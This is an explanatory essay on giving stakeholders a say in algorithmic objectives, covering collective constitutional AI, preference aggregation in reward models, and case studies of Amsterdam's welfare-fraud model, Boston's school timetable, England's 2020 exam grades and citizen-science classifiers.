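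Lee and colleagues then ran the collective rule on 1,760 past donations and compared it with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations across organisations | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

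Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, so the more even spread isn't evidence that participation helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would not produce it. But Lee and colleagues did not test a rule written without the participants, which might have done as well. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours, so it may overstate how well the software would work in practice.

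The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and leaves the choice to her, and nearly all the participants approved of this. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that grew out of the charity, reports in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* that dispatchers still routed every rescue in 2023. Its *People over algorithms* describes knowledge that they have and software lacks, such as which volunteer works from home and will take any last-minute trip nearby. A dispatcher who makes the final choice can consider attributes that the eight factors omit, but she can also ignore the stakeholders' votes.

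### Public rules for language models

A local charity can email most of its stakeholders, but a chatbot may affect hundreds of millions of people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what principles a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose participants to reflect the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding areas of agreement, where they voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

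Polis sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions. The researchers kept statements that had broad support across the groups, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's list. The public list emphasised impartiality and access for disabled people more. A model trained on it did as well as one trained on Anthropic's in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and showed less social bias.

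Because the public list was selected for agreement, it left out the subjects on which people most needed a decision. For example, it did not settle whether a model should put the common good ahead of individual rights, because the groups disagreed about that. The participants also had no power over Anthropic's products. The company trained the model for research, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3.

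In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a similar effort, which it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. The company turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some and held back others, including a proposal to allow more political content tailored to individual users, because it saw a risk of mass persuasion in that one.

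That may have been a wise decision, but OpenAI made it, not the participants. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) formalises this division of power by modelling an AI system as a voting rule that selects an output based on stakeholders' stated preferences. The company is not a voter in the model because it chooses the rule.

### Three communities discuss the public good

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, began without a particular system in mind. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes how 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, a district of London, discussed what public good meant to them in relation to AI. Two local residents in each place helped design the process and recruit people whom AI research usually misses. A third of the participants had experience of poverty, 26% had a disability, and 19% had faced exclusion because of their citizenship.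 The institute did not aim for a representative sample, and it struggled to recruit men from poorer backgrounds.

The workshops and interviews took place in late 2024. The institute's researchers then drew up four expectations and developed them with participants in March 2025. AI should be "pro-social and equitable", "relational and ethical", "future-focused and ambitious", and "responsibly deployed", which includes using it only where it is necessary and effective.

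No engineer could train a model on these expectations as they stand. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this difficulty is general. As more people's values are included, those values have less in common, until only ideas such as fairness and welfare remain, and these are too abstract to be an objective. The housing office's charter is vague for a similar reason, since almost everyone on the board would support justice as a goal.

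The study was not meant to produce an objective, however. O'Keeffe designed it so that people could easily reject AI altogether, which the two companies' exercises did not allow. Someone ranking four chatbot answers can't reply that a chatbot should not handle the question. Participants also wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives. The institute could pass this on to policymakers, but the participants made no binding decisions.

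### Combining rankings that conflict

Any exercise that gives many people a say needs a way to combine their answers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three reasonable conditions. If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranking should too. The group's order for X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third option. And no single person's ranking should always prevail.

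Majority voting fails because it may not produce a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another.

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons also combine conflicting preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the standard method can rank options by Borda count, or equivalently by their average win rate against the others.

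Suppose 100 tenants and applicants rank three rules for letting flats. Rule A puts local families first, rule B goes by need, and rule C is a lottery. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: local families first | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 110 |
| B: need | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 145 |
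| C: lottery | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 45 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest average win rate. A standard reward model gives each option a score *s* and predicts that a randomly chosen person will prefer option *i* to option *j* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

If the training data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted win rate equal its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options by Borda count. In this example, the model would predict that about 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. It can't fit all three results because a single score for each option can't represent disagreement between people.

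There is a case for B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last, and some of them may be newcomers whom rule A would shut out. A weakness of the Borda rule is that the result depends on whether C, the lottery, is on the list. If the office drops it, A beats B by 55 to 45. So an official who wants rule B can get it by adding an option that everyone considers worse than B. Letting C affect the result in this way breaks Arrow's second condition and gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list. In OpenAI's exercise, the company supplied the answers that people ranked.

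Lee and colleagues had a good reason to use the Borda rule anyway. The votes came from models that sometimes mispredicted people's choices, and some of the researchers had proved that the rule is likely to give the same result despite such errors. Rules that always follow the majority between two options lack this guarantee. Lee and colleagues also thought cheating would be almost impossible for participants, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee, but they had not tested this.

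Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range would show the office that people disagree about rule A. The office would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

Some decisions can have more than one winner. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) adapts the Method of Equal Shares, a rule for public budgets. Each voter controls an equal part of the money, and people who support a project pay for it together. If 100 tenants have £100,000 to spend on their estate, each controls £1,000. Forty-five of them could pay for a £40,000 playground even if the other 55 all wanted a car park. In the *Komitee* version, a citizens' committee also chose the fields in which projects should have an impact. Each field had its own virtual budget, so the committee's values affected which projects received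 money. Afterwards, each participant got a receipt showing how the software had spent their share.

The housing office could divide the year's 400 lettings between the two rules, even though it can't divide a single flat. If it let 220 flats under rule A and 180 under rule B, each group would decide a share of the flats in proportion to its size. This works only if both rules are acceptable. If rule A discriminates unlawfully, the office shouldn't use it for any of the flats.

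### Predicting people instead of asking them

Workshops are slow, so some researchers use models to predict what people would say. The food charity's stakeholders answered questions for a few hours, and models built from their answers could then vote on every donation. Other researchers have used language models to imitate members of the public. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer as that person would. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

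Simulations based only on details such as age and party are less reliable. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that the answers of ChatGPT's imaginary respondents had averages close to those of a real survey but varied too little, and that small changes in wording could alter the results. An office that relied on these simulations would think its tenants agreed with each other more than they do.

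Better models may fix these faults, but the objection that participation is valuable as a process would remain. On this view, taking part gives people a chance to learn, change their minds, challenge the question and hold someone responsible for the answer, which even a correct prediction does not.

The food charity provides some evidence for this view. One volunteer at first sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he had to write a rule, he decided that size should not matter, and he then retrained his model. A model based only on his first answers would have kept voting for a view he no longer held. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but one of them began to doubt this when she saw the volunteers' models. An accurate simulation could have shown her the same thing. But several other participants came to sympathise with the staff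 by making the choices themselves, and a simulation would not have had that effect.

All the participants told the researchers that the inclusive process made the software seem fairer and increased their trust. The study had no comparison group, and the participants were talking to the people who had built the system. One said he thought the software was fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers. Another trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. Her trust fell because she had learned something true, so a rise in trust would have been a poor measure of whether the process worked.

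Psychologists have more directly tested the effect of being heard. In an experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley published in 1990, students had to meet a target for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

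This supports the claim that people value being heard even when it doesn't affect the result, and a simulation can't give them that. It is also a reason not to use perceived fairness as an objective, because an organisation can raise it by listening politely to people after making its decision.

### Consultation that leaves power where it was

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make a project look legitimate without sharing power. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button participate by doing unpaid work that improves the product, but they have no say in what OpenAI does with their ratings. Participation as justice would require lasting relationships in which the people affected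 gain power.

Birhane and colleagues make a related criticism in *Power to the People?* (2022) and show how many different activities are called participation. Some people contribute data or help design a tool that an organisation has already decided to build. By contrast, Turkopticon lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, evaluate the people who hire them. The workers can use it to avoid bad employers whether or not Amazon listens to them.

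Even a sincere consultation may limit people to choices they don't want. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) examines systems that assign pupils to schools using families' rankings. A family can put the least bad school first but can't use the form to ask for a better one nearby. The paper accepts that collecting preferences, as Lee and colleagues did, can build trust where stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources. Where they don't, it argues, relying on preferences has created "only a facade of democracy". The housing office's applicants lack that equality, because someone with nowhere to live can't realistically refuse a bad set of choices.

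Contributing to a system doesn't give people control of it either. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems that combine components from many contributors, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. The paper suggests that the contributed models could one day vote on decisions using the Borda rule, possibly with more votes for those who contribute more. Such a vote would favour organisations with money and data over people who are affected by the system but have nothing to contribute.

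Amsterdam's participation council could object to a welfare algorithm but could not stop the city from trying it. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when officials consult people repeatedly without tangible results. People with the least spare time will probably stop coming first.

### Objectives that people can reopen

These criticisms apply more to one-off consultations than to participation that continues while a system is in use. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't precisely define a vague goal such as safety, and that developers need permanent channels through which stakeholders can help set the criteria.

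They distinguish uncertain norms from indeterminate ones. A norm is uncertain if a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, and indeterminate if nobody has agreed on a standard. The housing office could survey applicants to find out whether they prefer offers by phone or by letter. But if the people concerned have never settled whether a stay in a refuge should count for more than ten years on the waiting list, they have to decide, because collecting more data on their preferences won't reveal an answer.

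Stakeholders need a say at several points in a system's design, because a harmful choice may lie outside the objective. Dobbe and colleagues divide the design into what the system represents, what it optimises, and how people oversee it in use. In the housing office, applicants might ask the office to record why someone's papers are missing, argue about how much urgency should count, and demand a quick way to challenge a ranking. A consultation limited to the weights would cover only the argument about urgency.

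Dobbe and colleagues also apply the idea of a hard choice to groups. Unlike Sartre's student, a group has members with different interests and unequal power, so its hard choices are political. Dobbe and colleagues therefore regard deliberation as part of the purpose of AI safety, not just a way to achieve it. This gives the housing office a reason to let tenants discuss the rules even if a survey could predict the outcome, but the office must eventually end the discussion and rent out the flats.

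LaCroix treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions. He starts from the problem of an employer who delegates work, and identifies three ways an AI system can fail the people it is meant to serve. Its objective may be a bad proxy, those people may be unable to see what it does, or it may serve some of them at the expense of others. Fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, bringing in more groups makes it harder to write an objective that suits them all.

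This is why LaCroix rejects the idea that a fair procedure is enough. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair way to choose principles for AI. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who decides. But the principles they choose may still be a poor proxy, and people who can't inspect the system won't know whether it follows them. Public involvement therefore has to come with audits, incident reports and a right to contest decisions. He also expects alignment to become harder as systems spread to more uses and more kinds of people, which suggests that participation is easier to organise for a food charity's software than for a general chatbot.

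LaCroix goes further and argues that it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is when its goal is complex enough, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it as a better objective. That is too strong for many practical purposes, because an imperfect measure can show that a system needs correcting even if it would make a poor objective. Researchers found the bias in the health algorithm by comparing its scores with the chronic illnesses in patients' medical records, although chronic illness is not a complete measure of need.

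In the housing office, this approach might mean a standing panel of tenants and applicants that could see the error rates, add its own questions to the agenda and suspend the software until the board replied. The office would have to pay members for their time and reserve seats for newcomers to the district, since a panel of only current tenants could vote to exclude newcomers. The panel would also need some limits it could not overturn, such as the law against discrimination.

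## Four cases from public services and citizen science

When Amsterdam built software to screen welfare applications, it already had a panel similar to the one suggested for the housing office, but the panel could not suspend the software. Each of the four cases in this section had to serve several goals at once: the Amsterdam software, a school timetable in Boston, England's exam grades in 2020, and a change in how volunteers help scientists.

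### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every application for welfare benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, and applicants may wait longer for money they need.

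In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first check. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of reporting by the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It also wanted to avoid repeating a recent national scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over this in 2021.

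Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the Smart Check model and had the city run tests on its data. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how much each input adds to a prediction. It used 15 facts about an application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

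The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". This label was a weak proxy because, as city staff admitted, it was open to interpretation. The training data also differed from the population the model would be used on. More than half of the past cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After its comments, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning,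 who managed the later pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were afraid of another scandal. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved.

The developers had to decide what an unbiased model would look like. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original version.

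| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the last measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

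To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing such a system, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

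The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each labelled non-Western case counts as five-sixths of a case and each unlabelled one as one and a quarter, the labelled and unlabelled cases each total 50. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western group. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

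This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and it increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports considers the first side effect mathematically guaranteed, but the fairness theorems don't show that every improvement on one measure must worsen another.

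Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal rates for migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Officials were more encouraged by an internal test in which the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. They told the elected city council about the project in March 2023, the month they planned to start the pilot, and did not ask it to vote.

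The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

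The excess flags probably came from the unusual training data, and the city could have reduced them by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them and 12.3% of the men, women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference would be only about 22 people, which chance could easily produce. A larger trial might have settled the question, but it would have exposed more applicants to a system that might be discriminating against them.

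De Koning wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers who were also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

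Council members worried mainly that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that claimants had to document every small change in their lives, and that officials treated them with distrust. Smart Check did not optimise for any of these concerns. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city told the journalists that its own policy favoured trust, but national law obliged it to punish people for mistakes.

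### Boston's school timetable

In the winter of 2016, Boston's school district held a competition to find a better way of planning its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's method, which assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and then assigns buses to the routes. The method plans for the whole district at once instead of finding routes for each school and connecting them afterwards.

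In 2017 the district took 50 buses off the road. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019) reports that buses drove a million fewer miles that year and that the district spent the $5 million it saved on classrooms. A district official named Eger said that neither rides nor walks to stops had become longer. *From School Buses to Start Times* claims only that the average pupil's walking and riding times did not increase, so some pupils may have had longer journeys.

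The district also wanted teenagers to start school later, because research shows they need more sleep. As Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, many districts spread start times across the morning so that buses can serve several schools. Suppose three schools each need 20 buses. If they all start at 8.30, the district needs 60 buses, but if they start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, the same 20 might serve all three. Under that schedule, younger children have to start at 7.30 if teenagers don't.

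Eger told K-12 Dive that the district had not known how to change start times without raising transport costs. With 100 schools and three start times, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The MIT team used mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems that include whole-number choices, such as which of three start times to give a school. Its model calculated bus costs and start times together, and could include any number of other objectives the community wanted.

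Best Practice AI, a website that catalogues AI projects, lists three aims for the timetable: to use as few buses as possible, to have as many pupils as possible start after 8 a.m., and to satisfy parents. The district also hoped to reduce inequities between families. The proposed timetable would have changed start times for almost 85% of the district. Parents were furious because it would have changed the hours of younger children as well as teenagers. The district never introduced it.

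People disagree about what went wrong. The algorithm found a timetable that scored well on the aims the district had set, so in one sense it is unfair to blame it, as some do. But those aims may have left out the disruption caused by changing start times. A mother who works from 7 to 3 may have arranged her job, childcare and an older child's pick-up around the present timetable. Moving her son's school from 8.30 to 7.30 would upset all of these, even if a survey showed that most parents preferred the new time. A penalty for each minute of change would have kept the new timetable closer to the old one, but it would also have protected any existing unfairness.

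A second explanation is that the public in Boston debated one finished plan, and most families could see exactly what they would lose. The model could have produced many timetables with different balances of cost, sleep and disruption, like the frontier in the liver transplant study. Discussing several plans earlier might have shown the district which changes people could accept, but it would not have created enough popular start times for every school.

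Others blame existing privilege. They argue that families whose schools already had convenient hours were best placed to organise against a fairer distribution, and that the district gave in to them. Best Practice AI reports that the plan would also have harmed many black and brown families, but this doesn't refute the argument, because even more of them might have gained. To judge it, one would need to compare gains and losses by race and income among all families with those among the families who protested.

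The bus routes and the timetable involved the same district, the same researchers and much of the same mathematics. The new routes saved money without making the average journey longer, and the district was still using the method two years later. The timetable, however, could help some families only by giving others worse hours. This suggests that people opposed the timetable more because of what people would lose than because it used an algorithm.

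### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled the summer exams in England. Pupils still needed grades, especially for A levels, which decide many university places. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual's first aim was to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) lists four more: the same method for as many pupils as possible, no systematic disadvantage to any group, a process the exam boards could deliver on time, and a method that was easy to explain. Ofqual expected these aims to conflict and said it would look for the best balance.

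Schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-level results at A*, the highest grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the grades unchanged would have penalised pupils with strict teachers.

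Ofqual therefore used a statistical formula, which involved no machine learning, to predict each school's results in each subject. For every grade, it calculated the share of pupils who should receive that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who achieved the grade or better. The formula adjusts this for differences between year groups. For A levels, q is the share of this year's pupils expected to reach that grade or better, based on national patterns and their results in GCSEs, the exams most pupils take at 16. The same prediction for the earlier pupils is p. Finally, r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results are known, using the lower of the figures for past and present pupils.

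In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had a B or better. This year's group was somewhat stronger (q was 43.7% and p was 38.3%), and r was 0.89. The predicted share is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%. The school had 35 pupils, so the top 17 in its ranking received at least a B and the 18th received a C. A few past pupils had failed, so the pupil ranked 35th failed too. Exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries so that national totals came out as predicted.

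For large classes, the formula used the teachers' ranking but ignored the grades they had submitted. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in the subject during the reference years, and this year's group looked no stronger overall, the predicted share of A* grades was zero. An exceptional pupil there could get one only through the national adjustment. The housing office would make a similar mistake if it recorded this year's 20 lowest-ranked tenants in a building as bad payers because 20 tenants there had missed their rent last year.

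The formula also ignored trends in a school's results. Ofqual (2020) explained in a leaflet for schools that few schools' results had risen or fallen steadily enough over three years to support a forecast. That was a reasonable statistical judgement, but it disadvantaged pupils at schools that really had improved. A letter written before results day, later published by Schools Week (2021), warned that inequality would be "baked into the system" because the method would judge pupils by their schools' past results.

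Ofqual thought that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for small classes, so it gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both past and current pupils. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that this let affluent private schools with small classes escape the downgrading, while the formula penalised the best pupils at schools with poor past results.

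Exam boards issued the A-level grades on 13 August. Ofqual reported that 96.4% were within one grade of the teacher's grade. If there were 700,000 results, about as many as in 2019, the remaining 3.6% would be roughly 25,000 grades that differed by two or more. A pupil could lose a university place over a difference of even one grade.

It is less clear that poorer pupils lost more as a group. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups overall. Final grades fell further below teachers' grades for better-off pupils at A and A*, and for poorer pupils at lower grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) also concluded that attainment gaps between groups had not widened. It described the belief that poorer pupils had lost out as a key cause of the public anger.

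These findings are consistent with the complaints about individual pupils. Suppose that, at a school with weak past results, the formula gives a C to a pupil who deserves an A, and an A to a classmate who deserves a C. The school's average and the gap between rich and poor are still correct, but two grades are badly wrong. Preserving existing gaps is also a modest standard of justice, because it accepts the inequality of earlier years as the baseline. Ofqual had checked its results mainly for groups, and expected appeals to deal with errors affecting individuals.

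Before results day, Ofqual told schools in its *letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it had chosen the model that gave the fairest and most accurate results possible. When it tested the model on 2019 data, predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It also compared the model's accuracy with the normal variation between examiners. But in these tests Ofqual assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. People also tend to accept a marker's error more readily than one made by a formula that doesn't assess their work, and an exam gives pupils a chance to do better than expected.

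The aim of preventing grade inflation had been stated publicly beforehand, although Coyle says it had not. Ministers told Parliament in March 2020 that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years, and 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation supported its proposed aims. But the regulators did not publish the full method until results day, partly because they were short of time and partly because they feared influencing teachers' grades and worrying pupils. People had therefore agreed to a list of attractive aims without seeing how the compromise between them would affect someone at their school.

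On 17 August the government abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis GCSE AS and A level* (2020) reports that every pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. At least 13.9% of A-level grades must therefore have been A*, the share Ofqual had wanted to avoid. According to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, schools with weaker past results gained most from teachers' grades. This was probably because they had more room to rise. Pupils with strict teachers lost the protection the formula was meant to give them against generous grading at other schools, and other year groups had to compete with higher grades.

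### Classifiers in citizen science

Cochrane Crowd asks volunteers to sort medical research, and Snapshot Wisconsin asks them to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Both projects used people's past answers to train a classifier, software that does the same sorting. The classifier now handles the simplest cases and leaves the unusual ones to volunteers, according to Nesta's *Design choices at the heart of AI for CI* (collective intelligence).

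If software can reliably sort 70,000 of a project's 100,000 photographs, volunteers who used to take ten months can finish the rest in about three, provided that the hard photographs left to them take no longer than the easy ones. Researchers get their data sooner, and volunteers don't spend time on photographs that software can sort. For a medical review, faster sorting may also mean that doctors learn sooner which treatments work.

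Besides collecting labels, citizen science projects aim to teach people about science and change how they treat the environment. These benefits depend on volunteers enjoying the work enough to continue. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that evaluations of both projects found a risk that the remaining tasks would be too hard and monotonous, discouraging volunteers. For example, a volunteer who used to see a clear picture of a deer between difficult ones might now see twenty blurred tails in a row.

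Nesta describes the loss of volunteers as a risk, but gives no figures for how many left or how much time was saved, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Losing them could still reduce efficiency in the long run, because a project that adds new cameras or new kinds of research will need people to label new examples. If experienced volunteers have left by then, the classifier may become less accurate when they are no longer there to correct it.

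Much less is at stake here than in the other three cases, because volunteers can stop whenever they like and nobody loses a benefit or a university place. Participation also means less, since volunteers contribute work but don't necessarily have a say in how the project runs. Project managers could ask them which photographs they prefer to sort. Some may prefer hard cases, while others may want an easy half-hour after work, and software that can recognise easy photographs can also save some for them. That would slow the sorting slightly, which would be a loss only if sorting were the project's sole aim.

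### Where the failures came from

Three of these four cases became known largely because a public body abandoned its plan, so they can't show how often optimisation fails. But they can refute general claims. Amsterdam's case refutes the claim that bias tests, expert advice and consultation are enough to make a system fair, because the city used all three.

Comparisons within a case are more informative. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models for their 2020 grades, and that all four failed to win public confidence. One mistake in Ofqual's formula therefore probably didn't cause the whole problem. But the four countries shared a pandemic, a tight schedule and much of the same press, so they aren't four independent tests.

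The table separates three sources of failure, though most of the cases involve more than one.

| | Measurement | Conflict between goals | How people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Subjective labels and untypical training data | Correcting one bias worsened others | The city overrode the Participation Council |
| Boston | Disruption to families is hard to count | Better hours for some meant worse hours for others | Public debate centred on one finished plan |
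| England | No exam results for individual pupils | Stable national totals against fair individual grades | Pupils saw the full method only on results day |
| Citizen science | Sorted items are easier to count than volunteers' enjoyment | Speed against rewarding work | Few projects publish the trade-offs they considered |

We can tell these sources apart by asking what would have prevented the failure. Better data might have stopped Smart Check from flagging too many people, and a larger trial could have shown whether its bias was real. Neither would have satisfied the Participation Council, which objected to experimenting on claimants at all. Amsterdam's technical failure was therefore mainly a measurement problem, but its dispute with the Participation Council was about who had the right to decide.

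In Boston, perfect measurement would not have resolved most of the conflict. Even if the district had known exactly how much each family valued each start time, it would not have had enough good ones. A better process might have produced a timetable that people accepted, or shown that they preferred to pay for more buses. Either would have been better than paying for a plan and then dropping it.

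The English case looks like a conflict between goals that missing measurements made much worse. In a normal year, exams provide evidence about each pupil, and examiners can keep national standards steady by moving the grade boundaries. Without exams, Ofqual could control how many pupils got each grade but had little evidence for deciding which pupils should get it. No formula could have recovered that information from a school's past results. Ofqual might have reduced the damage by publishing the method earlier and having people review the most surprising grades before pupils saw them.

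In citizen science, the most likely fault is an omitted attribute, which may be the easiest of the four to repair. A project can ask volunteers whether they still enjoy the work, count how many return, and change the mix of tasks within a week. An applicant under investigation or a pupil seeking a university place can't wait for a designer to learn from the first attempt.

The three public bodies could stop their systems, but then had to rely on something else. England replaced its formula with teachers' grades that varied in generosity. Boston kept its old start times, including the early starts for teenagers that it had wanted to change. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
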